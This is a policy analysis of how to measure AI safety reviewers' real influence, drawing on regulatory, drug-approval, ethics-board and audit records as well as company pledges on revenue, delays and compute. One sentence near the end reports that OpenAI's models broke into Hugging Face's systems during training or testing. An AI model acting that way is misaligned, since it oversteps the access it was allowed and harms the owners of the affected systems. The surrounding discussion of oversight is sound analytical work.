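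Reviewers may also choose objections that make commercial sense. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, covers several papers that advise staff to stress the long-term benefits of responsible AI when a company is concerned about profit. It also cites evidence that some companies adopt ethical practices only where these suit their business. A reviewer who takes the advice will tend to object only when the safer choice is also profitable. The resulting log would contain many successful objections, but few in which the company gave up profit for safety.

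Dahl met the same problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their power over Senate decisions between 1946 and 1954. They wanted to know how the Senate's decisions changed when a senator worked for or against a bill, but nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl pointed out that a senator who always guessed which side would win and voted with it would rank at the top without having influenced anyone. He called this the problem of the chameleon. The weak firm's reviewers act like this senator when they raise only the ten objections they expect to win.

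Bachrach and Baratz make the same point about a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. All his proposals become law, but that doesn't give him power over Congress.

Dahl's solution was to ignore the votes of chameleons, which requires knowing who they are. An AI company has a better option. It can ask its reviewers whether they would ship each product as proposed, and have them answer even if they don't plan to object. If the weak firm's reviewers answered honestly, its log would show 100 "no" answers but only ten objections, revealing 90 objections that were never raised. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might still say yes, so the answers would have to be confidential.

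A reviewer who stays silent may be self-censoring, may have looked into the risk and decided it was small, or may have missed it altogether. Letting reviewers answer "probably not" would also record hunches like those of the GPT-4o testers.

### When the count is still informative

Some of Priest and Klein's readers concluded that win rates contain no information, and Priest and Klein held nearly the same view. Klerman and Lee think this is largely false, because lawsuits settle less often than Priest and Klein believed and selection is only partial. They cite a study by Siegelman and Donohue, who expected people to bring weaker employment discrimination cases during recessions because it was harder to find another job. Plaintiffs did win less often during recessions, whereas their win rate would have stayed the same if selection had cancelled out every difference.

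Changes within one company can also be informative. Suppose the weak firm gives its reviewers real power at the start of the second year, and they start winning 90% of their disputes. Product teams take a year to notice, then begin dropping dangerous ideas before review.

| Year | Dangerous ideas reviewed | Override rate | Contested success rate | Dangerous products shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
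| 1 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 90 |
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 90% | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 90% | 1 |

The sudden rise and fall in the override rate is good evidence that reviewers gained power and product teams adapted. Someone who compared only the first and third rates would miss both changes. If the contested success rate had jumped in the second year because reviewers had stopped raising hopeless objections, the number of disputes would have fallen that year, but it stayed at 100.

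This reasoning holds only if the company keeps its definitions the same, its teams propose similar kinds of products, and reviewers remain equally willing to object. AI companies will struggle to meet the second condition because their models change so quickly. A jump in overrides after the release of a much more capable model may only mean that reviewers had more to object to. The comparison is most convincing when the company can date the rule change and the figures shift soon afterwards.

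Comparing two executives at the same company can also be informative. Klerman and Lee note that many studies find judges' characteristics affect case outcomes, which wouldn't be visible if selection removed all the differences. If reviewers win 70% of disputes before one executive and 20% before another, the executives probably have different attitudes to risk, provided that product teams can't choose who hears their case.

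A company with no overrides across many reviews might have product teams that anticipate every objection, but they would need to predict their reviewers almost perfectly. If misjudgements led to an override in 1% of reviews, the chance of seeing none in 500 reviews would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A company that reported no overrides in 500 reviews of unfamiliar products, with a lot of money at stake, would therefore need to explain why. This calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, and a lack of overrides is much weaker evidence when a company has few launches. Even at an override rate of 10%, a company with six major launches a year would have no overrides in about half of all years.

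An override rate of zero can also result from deference. According to Cameron and McCarty, some scholars have argued that early US presidents felt they should use the veto only to protect the Constitution. If so, Congress could pass laws that a president disliked without much fear of a veto. Safety reviewers who regard their veto as a last resort could have equally little influence, whatever powers the company's rules give them.

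The number of agreed material changes helps distinguish a strong safety team from a weak one when overrides are rare. If reviewers have no overrides but obtain dozens of agreed delays and restrictions, product teams probably take them seriously. If reviewers obtain no agreed changes either, product teams may have become very good at anticipating their objections, or the reviewers may approve whatever they see.

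The number of overruled objections is better evidence than any of the rates, because each one is a case where reviewers wanted a material change and didn't get it. If the weak firm logged all 90 of its overruled objections, readers could tell it apart from the strong firm. A large number also suggests that reviewers feel free to object, and a company has little reason to exaggerate it. A small number could mean either that the company listens to its reviewers or that they have given up objecting.

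A large number of overruled objections is a bad sign only if the objections were reasonable. Reviewers who know they'll be blamed for any accident may object to almost everything, and a company might be right to overrule most of those objections. The company could check by recording how many of the products it shipped against advice later caused the harm that reviewers had predicted. It would need to wait long enough for slow harms to appear, and to allow for serious risks that happened not to materialise.

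## What happened when other institutions measured their reviewers' influence?

Several public institutions record how often decisions went the way their reviewers wanted, which AI companies rarely publish. Researchers have compared some of these figures with the underlying documents and found that they were usually a poor guide to the reviewers' influence. The four institutions in the table differ in who reviews whom and who makes the final decision.

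| Field | Who reviews | Who decides | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation | OIRA, a White House office, reviews agencies' draft rules | The agency, though OIRA can hold up a rule | Rules that pass with or without change, go back to the agency or are withdrawn |
| Drug approval | Committees of outside experts advise on drugs | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | How often the FDA's action matches the committee's vote |
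| Research on people | Ethics boards review planned studies | The board, which can refuse a study | Approvals, requests for changes and refusals |
| Government audit | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal agencies | The agency or Congress | Share of recommendations implemented |

### Regulations that passed "with change"

OIRA records the result of each review it finishes. In the year to June 2002, about half of the drafts it reviewed passed with changes and a third passed without changes. Agencies withdrew 50 drafts, OIRA returned 21, and 35 had other results.

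In its 2003 study, GAO examined 85 rules from nine health, safety and environmental agencies, all labelled by OIRA as changed, returned or withdrawn. GAO concluded that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them: the 17 changed rules mentioned earlier, seven of the nine returned rules and one that an agency withdrew at OIRA's request. The other two returned rules were drafts that agencies had submitted improperly. Treating all 85 labels as signs of significant influence would therefore have overstated OIRA's influence more than threefold. GAO left out the rules that OIRA passed unchanged, so 25 out of 85 isn't the rate for all the rules OIRA reviewed.

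The reviewers' influence also varied widely by agency. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote 14 of the 17 significantly changed rules, and the Department of Transportation wrote six of the seven that OIRA returned for substantive reasons. A single rate for the whole government would hide this variation, just as a single rate for a large AI company could hide a product group where safety reviews never override commercial priorities.

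OIRA's influence often had little to do with making rules safer. In 22 of the 25 cases, its actions appeared to affect a rule's costs and benefits or the agency's estimates of them. For example, it suggested a more flexible approach to protecting wildlife from power stations' cooling water intakes, with somewhat smaller expected benefits at a much lower expected cost. That may have been good policy, but it shows that reviewers can have a high rate of changes while making rules less protective. An AI company's log should therefore record whether each change made the product more or less cautious.

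OIRA returned more drafts, then fewer, as one would expect if reviewers became stricter and agencies adapted. A new administrator took over in July 2001 and saw the office as more of a "gatekeeper" and less of a "counselor". In the next eight months, OIRA returned 21 of nearly 400 drafts, more than in the previous seven years combined. In the following 15 months, it returned two of more than 850, or about 0.2%. Agencies may have learned what OIRA would send back. OIRA may also have settled more disagreements before formal submission, since it told GAO that its informal reviews were increasing. Either way, the low return rate didn't mean that the office had lost its power.

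Outside parties, most often the businesses that a rule would regulate, had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 rules. In seven of those cases, OIRA made some of the same requests. For instance, steel manufacturers and a chemical company had opposed listing manganese as hazardous before OIRA suggested dropping it. GAO couldn't tell whether the contacts had influenced OIRA, because OIRA might have reached the same view on its own.

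Something similar could happen at an AI company if a sales executive persuades reviewers to soften a request before they write it down. The log would then show an agreed change, or no request at all. OIRA must keep a public log of its meetings with outside groups about rules under review, and a company could similarly record who spoke to its reviewers about a pending launch.

### How much of the text changed?

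Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, tried to measure the size of the changes directly. They compared the final draft that each agency sent to OIRA with the rule it later published, using free plagiarism-detection software to calculate what percentage of the text differed. The software counted both additions and deletions but ignored small changes in punctuation, formatting and order.

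The average difference was 18.4%, but the median was 11%. Scores ranged from 1% to 86%, and some heavily rewritten rules pulled the average up. These figures cover 119 rules on which interest groups had lobbied OIRA, out of about 1,500 that it reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups were more likely to lobby on rules with large economic effects, so the average for all rules could be quite different.

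The text tended to change more when more groups had lobbied. Each extra meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with about 2.3 percentage points more change. For meetings attended only by public interest groups, the estimate was about five points but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it may first appear that business has more influence than public interest groups. Haeder and Yackee also caution that lobbying may not have caused the changes.

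Another of their results supports the idea that reviewers have much of their influence early. Each additional formal OIRA review of a rule was associated with three to four percentage points less change at the final stage. This would make sense if agencies had already made many of the changes OIRA wanted, which a comparison starting with the final draft would miss.

Comparing texts doesn't show who asked for a change, and the amount of new text is only a rough guide to the change's importance. In one of Haeder and Yackee's examples, a drug company group asked OIRA to delay the start date of a rule affecting an asthma drug, and the final rule gave the drug an extra year. An extra year could matter a great deal to a manufacturer, but adding it takes only a few words. To account for this, the researchers read the changes, graded each as minor, moderate or major, and repeated their analysis with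 the grades included. Their conclusions about lobbying stayed the same.

An AI company could compare its launch plans in the same way at almost no cost. But raising the bill-paying assistant's payment limit from $50 to $5,000 would change only one figure in the plan, while rewriting the introduction might change several pages. The software would therefore work best for finding launches that changed during review, which a person could then read and classify.

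### When the FDA disagrees with its advisers

Before the FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. These committees also include patient, community and industry representatives, and usually vote at a public meeting. The FDA can ignore the vote, so the committees have the same kind of power as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Unlike OpenAI, though, the FDA doesn't sell the product it decides on.

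Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on medical products. The FDA went against the vote 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than its advisers. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided, which is a reason for AI companies to record how many reviewers supported an objection and how strongly.

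The FDA looked less cautious on safety actions, such as adding a warning to a drug's label or taking the drug off the market. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 27 of the meetings concerned such actions. The FDA departed from the vote in 13 of them, nearly half, and in 12 of those 13 it had not taken a recommended action within a year. These cases resemble disputes over a product that already has customers.

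A later study seems to show the opposite pattern for new drugs. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions eventually matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. When the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it had usually approved a drug that the committee had voted against.

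| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it within a year | FDA approved it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because they leave out eight votes on drugs that a committee later voted on again. In six of these cases, the committee first opposed the drug and then supported it. Counting those six, the FDA eventually approved 26 of the 66 drugs that a committee had voted against, or 39%.

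Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from differences in how long they followed each case. Zhang and colleagues followed each case for one year, and many refusals turn out to be delays. By Brennan's figures, the FDA declined to approve 48 new products that a committee had supported, but later approved 29 of them. Counting those 29 as agreements would lower the disagreement rate from 22% to about 14%. An AI company would face the same choice with a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which looked blocked in September but only delayed by the time November came. The company should set the follow-up period in advance and publish the result both at the initial decision and at the end of that period.

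The figures for new drugs also show why the overall rate is a bad summary. Between the two dates, overall agreement rose slightly, from 86% to 88%, while the FDA's agreement with unfavourable votes fell from 88% to 67%. Most votes were favourable, so the extra approvals of drugs that committees had supported outweighed those of drugs they had opposed.

A high rate of agreement can also arise by chance. If the FDA had approved the same number of new drugs but picked them at random, it would still have matched about 62% of the votes. An AI company whose reviewers recommended launching 95% of its products could launch everything and still claim to follow their advice 95% of the time, so the useful figure is how often it follows advice not to launch.

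Even that figure needs care, because a later approval doesn't always overrule the committee. The median time between an unfavourable vote and approval was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable one, and new evidence may have appeared in between. The FDA followed one committee's advice to wait for trial results before approving a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab. But it approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the results their committees had wanted. A log should record the condition reviewers set and whether the company had met it by the launch.

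Nobody knows how much the votes affect the FDA's decisions. Its approval rate for new drugs was more than 60 percentage points higher after favourable votes than after unfavourable ones, but committees presumably vote against weaker drugs, which the FDA might have refused anyway. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA or may merely predict its decision. They also note that the FDA could set up a committee to favour the decision it wants.

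### The advice that nobody asked for

The FDA can also avoid an unwelcome vote by not holding one. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while the share of votes that the FDA followed stayed fairly steady. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that committees considered more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. The agreement rate therefore covered a much smaller part of the FDA's work.

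The FDA may have had innocent reasons. Meetings take a lot of time and money, and the pandemic disrupted its work, though it could have held the meetings online. A recent research review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, suggests instead that, to protect its reputation, the FDA avoids going back to its committees before controversial reversals. Daval and colleagues did find that it rarely consulted a committee again before approving a drug the committee had opposed, but their data don't show why.

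An AI company could improve its figures in the same way if executives chose which launches to send for review. Its reviewers might win 90% of their disputes without ever seeing the most dangerous product. The share of launches reviewed should therefore appear next to any success rate.

The FDA's own scientists are a closer match for safety staff at an AI company, because they work for the organisation that makes the decision. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* covers their reviews of new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. Disagreements were common, including over whether to approve a drug and which patients should get it.

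Outsiders could study these disputes because the FDA published its specialists' reviews. The published record leaves out anything they settled in conversation, as well as drugs that the FDA turned down, where objections may have succeeded. The FDA has since begun publishing a single combined review instead of separate ones from each discipline and the agency's leadership, and the study questions whether disagreements will still be visible. An AI company that published only an agreed final report, even a long and honest one, would hide its disputes too.

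### Ethics boards rarely refuse

Universities and hospitals usually need approval from an ethics board before doing medical research on people. In the United States, federal rules let these boards approve a study, refuse it or require changes first. Boards rarely refuse a study outright but often request changes. British committees can issue a provisional opinion, asking researchers for more information or changes before making a final decision.

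Researchers can't begin a study until the ethics board is satisfied, so they have a strong reason to do what it asks. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the boards' influence and make them look almost powerless, as counting only vetoes does with presidents. But counting every requested change would make the boards look more useful than anyone has shown them to be. Many requests concern the wording of consent forms, which explain a study and its risks to participants. Some of these changes might make the explanation clearer and help someone decide not to join a dangerous study, while others might just add legal wording that makes the form harder to read.

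*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) collected studies of US ethics boards, known as institutional review boards (IRBs). The studies showed that boards applied the same rules differently and took different amounts of time, but none had evaluated how effective the boards were. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office was still recommending that federal regulators look for ways to measure how well boards protect participants.

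The effect of review is hard to measure because serious injuries are uncommon in most kinds of research and there are few unreviewed studies for comparison. Researchers could test some changes separately, for example by giving half of a group of volunteers the original consent form and the other half the revised one, then comparing how well each half understood the risks.

AI companies can run such tests more easily. If reviewers ask for a stricter filter, engineers can give the same thousand dangerous requests to the product with and without the filter and count the harmful answers. They can also count how many harmless requests each version refuses. These tests wouldn't measure slower harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but they would show whether many of the changes reviewers won had made the product safer.

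US ethics boards must also keep records much like the decision log described earlier. Their minutes must include the votes, the reasons for requiring changes or refusing a study, and a summary of any disputes and how the board resolved them. Universities keep these records for studies that are often far smaller than a major AI launch, so companies can't reasonably say that keeping them is impractical.

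### A target for following advice

GAO also publishes a measure of its own influence. Its auditors examine federal agencies on behalf of Congress and recommend improvements, which the agencies can decline to make. In the 2025 fiscal year, GAO made 1,833 new recommendations. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives the latest implementation rate as 77%, below the target of 80%.

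GAO changed its measure in 2025, so the rise to 77% from 70% the year before isn't evidence of a recovery. It used to give agencies four years to carry out a recommendation and now gives them five. By these definitions, both figures describe the recommendations GAO made in fiscal 2020, of which agencies had implemented 70% by the end of 2024 and 77% a year later. The rise shows that agencies kept working on old recommendations, but it doesn't show whether they had become more responsive.

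GAO explained the change openly and had a sensible reason, since problems that involve several agencies take longer to fix. Still, a new definition can easily look like better performance. An AI company that changed its follow-up period should publish the old measure alongside the new one for a few years.

Some recommendations are implemented too late to count in GAO's five-year implementation rate. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that help student loan borrowers, and the Department of Education set them in October 2024. GAO listed this among its achievements for 2025, but the 2025 implementation rate covers only recommendations from 2020. The rate also leaves out partly implemented recommendations. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* also gives a figure of 77% for its work on duplicated government programmes, made up of 72% that agencies or Congress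 had fully addressed and 5% that they had partly addressed. This figure measures something different from the implementation rate, and the two are equal by coincidence.

GAO has stricter rules for counting a recommendation as implemented than for counting it as important. Its staff have to verify that the agency acted, and a senior executive and a separate quality office then check their work. AI companies would benefit from a similar step. A chief executive might side with the reviewers, and engineers might drop the promised safeguard two months later because it slows the product down. A log that ends with the decision would still record an override.

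But the implementation rate gives every recommendation equal weight, however much it matters. GAO advised the Small Business Administration to strengthen its checks on pandemic loans, and it credits the resulting improvements with saving $16.6 billion. It also advised the government's disaster agency to explain in a grant guide how to report fraud, which was worth doing but presumably much easier.

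This gives the auditors a reason to ask for less. They write the recommendations and then report what share agencies carry out, so the surest way to reach 80% would be to recommend things agencies were about to do anyway. There is no direct evidence that GAO does this. Its implementation rate stayed below 80% in every year from 2020 to 2025. That is mildly reassuring, because an office determined to hit the target could probably have done so. GAO has also kept the 80% target for 2026 and 2027.

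Other targets give the auditors a reason to take on harder problems. GAO aims for $50 billion a year in financial benefits and achieved $62.7 billion in 2025. To claim a benefit, staff must document that GAO's work helped cause it, and experienced reviewers from outside the audit team check the largest claims. GAO also keeps a list of priority recommendations and sent letters about them to the heads of 31 departments and agencies in 2025.

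Valuing recommendations in money only partly solves the problem of how to weight them. In a 2026 report on its unimplemented recommendations, GAO says that many have valuable benefits, such as better national security, that it can't credibly put a price on. AI safety reviewers would have the same difficulty with a change that made a rare disaster slightly less likely. If a company set its reviewers a target for the share of their advice it followed, they could meet the target by asking for small fixes and not raising concerns about the launch date. It would be safer to publish separate rates for minor and material changes, without setting a target.

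GAO's 77% rate also counts many recommendations that agencies agreed with from the start, along with ones they resisted, so it doesn't measure how often GAO overcame resistance. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be the share of all the changes reviewers requested that the company made, including those that nobody opposed.

GAO's experience with OIRA shows how long contested recommendations can take. In 1998, GAO recommended better guidance on documenting what OIRA's reviews had changed, but OIRA's parent office disagreed and did not act. The office also rejected most of the recommendations in the 2003 study. In 2009, GAO again asked for guidance that would make the reviews more transparent, and this time the office generally agreed. An annual success rate would have recorded two failures and then a success, without showing that all three were part of the same 11-year dispute.

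### Reviewers with the law behind them

An AI company could copy most of these methods, but it shouldn't use the percentages as a standard. For example, the FDA followed two thirds of its committees' unfavourable votes on new drugs. A company that followed two thirds of its reviewers' objections wouldn't necessarily give them as much influence as those committees had, because the reviewers' position is so different.

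The FDA's advisers can vote against a drug without risking their careers because they have jobs elsewhere. The law generally requires their meetings to be open, so the FDA can't overrule them in secret. When it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite their nearly unanimous vote against it, the public knew, and the decision damaged the agency's reputation. Safety reviewers at an AI company usually work for the people they are advising, and the public may never learn that they objected.

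OIRA has no formal power to rewrite a rule, but it acts for the president. It can delay a rule indefinitely or make an agency withdraw it, according to research that Haeder and Yackee cite, so most agencies do what it suggests. GAO can't compel agencies to act either, but it works for Congress, which controls their budgets and can question their leaders in public. An AI company's reviewers would have similar backing only if the board or a regulator regularly asked what had happened to their advice.

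Ethics boards are the most useful comparison because many of them belong to the institution whose research they review. Their members may be colleagues of the scientists who want approval, and the institution may lose a grant if they refuse. Federal rules protect them from some of this pressure. A board needs at least one member with no other connection to the institution, and members can't help review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. Most importantly, the institution's leaders can't approve a study the board has refused, though they can stop one it has approved.

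At OpenAI, only the Safety and Security Committee has legal support of this kind, through the company's terms with Delaware's attorney general. OpenAI or any other developer could adopt the ethics boards' rule at any time and forbid executives to approve what their reviewers had refused. But universities are bound by a federal regulation they can't repeal, while an AI company can usually rewrite its own policy, as several did with their promises to pause development.

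## What other evidence shows how much a company will give up for safety?

A company's budgets, schedules and staff can also show how much it will give up for safety, without anyone having to decide who won an argument. The most direct evidence is a written limit on how much revenue safety work may cost, though outsiders usually see such limits only when someone leaks them. Delays and computing budgets are easier to find but harder to interpret. Employees can describe pressures that companies don't record, but the few who speak publicly may not be typical.

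### A limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Reuters reported this from an internal document in November 2025, in an article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The team dealt with fraudulent adverts, not AI models, but an AI company could set a similar limit on how many paying customers its misuse filters may turn away.

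Such a limit shows, in advance and in dollars, the most a company will give up for safety, whereas with an override rate, readers have to infer from past disputes what the company might be willing to lose. The limit also reveals some of the proposals that staff never make because they expect to be overruled, which a decision log misses. Staff who know about the limit won't propose a crackdown that would cost $500 million, so the log would contain no overruled objection.

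According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk, so the team's limit was only about 4% of that revenue. The limit also had to cover honest adverts that the team blocked by mistake. If these made up a quarter of the lost revenue, only about $101 million was left for removing fraud.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud. His reply has some support from another of Meta's targets, which was to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from about 10.1% to 7.3% during 2025. At 2024 revenue, that would mean removing about $4.6 billion of adverts a year. Meta might lose much less than that, because other advertisers would buy some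 of the space.

But the manager in charge of the vetting told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." A projection had the same effect as a limit if the team treated it as one.

The documents also show that Meta decided against checking the identity of every advertiser, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion and could lose it up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. It chose to introduce the checks only where the law required them. In places with such laws, Meta's tests found that scam adverts fell by as much as 29%. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that advertisers Meta considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue. A list of safety measures that an AI developer costed and then rejected would also be useful evidence, because many of them would never reach a formal review.

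Technical settings can also show how much a company will give up for safety. Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud, and charged suspects below that threshold more for their adverts. Banning 20 advertisers right at the threshold would remove 19 fraudsters and one honest business. If Meta chose the threshold by weighing wrongful bans against missed fraud, it considered losing one honest advertiser about as bad as keeping 19 dishonest ones. An AI company makes a similar choice when it sets the threshold at which a filter blocks a request.

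A revenue limit is easy to collect, since the finance department already has it. Getting a company to publish it is harder, and a company required to do so might start sharing its limits only by word of mouth. A limit also doesn't show how much harm each dollar prevents. Some limits are sensible, because a fraud team with no limit on lost revenue could ban thousands of honest businesses to catch a few criminals.

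### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from text and other data. The company's chief executive announced the delay on 30 November, in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He said Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

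The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a much smaller estimate: its model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Six weeks is the calendar delay, or how much later one stage of the work begins. The effect on when the world reaches a particular level of danger is smaller, two to three days, because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving their training methods while they wait, and the postponed model will benefit from whatever they find.

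Starting pretraining late may not delay the finished model. Suppose a new model needs three months of pretraining and a better training method for the next stage, which researchers will take five months to develop. If pretraining starts six weeks late, it finishes after four and a half months, and the company still has to wait for the method, so the model is finished no later than it would have been. If the method takes only four months, the late start delays the model by two weeks.

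Anthropic also promised a shorter but repeated delay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

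| Measure | Calendar delay | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 42 days, once | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Anthropic's waiting period, if it continues | 14 days after each new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| A longer waiting period, as proposed for legislation | 60 days after each new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

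The shorter wait has the larger effect because it slows every round of AI-assisted research. The effect is still limited, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

All these estimates depend on one group's model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland stresses that similar estimates from it have wide uncertainty ranges. The AI Futures Project also wants governments to pause this research altogether, so it has a higher standard for an adequate delay than Anthropic does. But its reasoning about the six weeks doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because a company that postpones one stage and continues the rest will usually lose less time than the announcement implies.

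Even if the delay has little effect on dangerous capabilities, the next model will be safer if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what protections the company had in November and what it added by January. In Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler made a similar point about earlier slowdowns. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" and said that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

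It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. If its next product comes out six weeks late, it could lose sales even though dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

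Some critics think the promise shows how little the company will sacrifice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. This treats the 14 days as a maximum, like Meta's 0.15%, but Anthropic described them as an experiment and a first small step. Its chief executive also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. Anthropic could support this by publishing how much it expected to lose from each decision.

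Calendar delays are easy to measure because they need only a planned date and an actual one. But the company has to record the planned date before it decides on the delay, or outsiders can't tell whether training would have begun in November. Estimating effects takes a lot of work, and the estimates are easy to dispute, because someone has to model what would have happened otherwise.

### A fifth of the computing power

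In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it.

OpenAI never came close to giving the team the promised 20% of its computing power, according to six people familiar with the team's work. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had to rely on the ordinary quarterly budget and that leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the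 team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was also hard to check because nobody had settled what it meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in the first year and claimed to be on schedule.

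The starting date also mattered. If OpenAI's total computing power tripled every year, an amount equal to 20% of its 2023 supply would be about 7% of the supply in 2024 and 2% in 2025. A company could keep such a promise while devoting a shrinking share of its computing power to safety. A clearer pledge would specify the amount for each year, what it is a percentage of, and the quality of the chips.

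The refused requests may be better evidence than the broken pledge. A safety team that is denied the chips it asks for has lost a dispute over resources, much as reviewers can lose a dispute over a launch. Most companies that ration chips probably record how many each team requested and received, so they could easily produce yearly totals for safety teams and product teams.

OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it expanded its automated monitoring of what models do during training and testing. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run (their inference compute). eWeek misread this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which would be far more.

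The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power goes to the work it monitors. If that share is 30%, monitoring uses another 6% of the total, compared with 1% if the share is 5%.

Spending on monitoring is evidence of effort, because OpenAI could have used the same chips for research or customers. But it is a poor measure of safety. If engineers found a way to catch the same misbehaviour with half the computing power, OpenAI would be just as safe while spending less on safety. Monitoring also protects OpenAI from lawsuits, so some of it would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit.

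*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a fuller account of how companies use their chips. Each company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. It would then sort the jobs into categories, adjust for chip quality and publish each category's share of its computing power, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's invented example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 4% for filters that catch misuse, and 4% for research that doesn't make AI more capable.

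The sorting is difficult because much safety work also improves the product. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less dangerous and easier to sell. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer, but they admit that they have no crisp definition. A company would probably prefer to call the same work safety research, and could then report a much larger safety budget without reassigning any chips. Their measure is also the most expensive of these to collect, because it requires logging, classification and audits.

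Counting teams or staff is easier but has a similar problem. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, according to an update in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for separate risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. An outsider could therefore record the same reorganisation as the loss of a whole team or as no change, depending on whether they count teams or staff.

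### Time to test

Testing time reflects commercial pressure because each extra day can delay a launch. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The family that sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide also accused it of rushing safety testing of the original GPT-4o.

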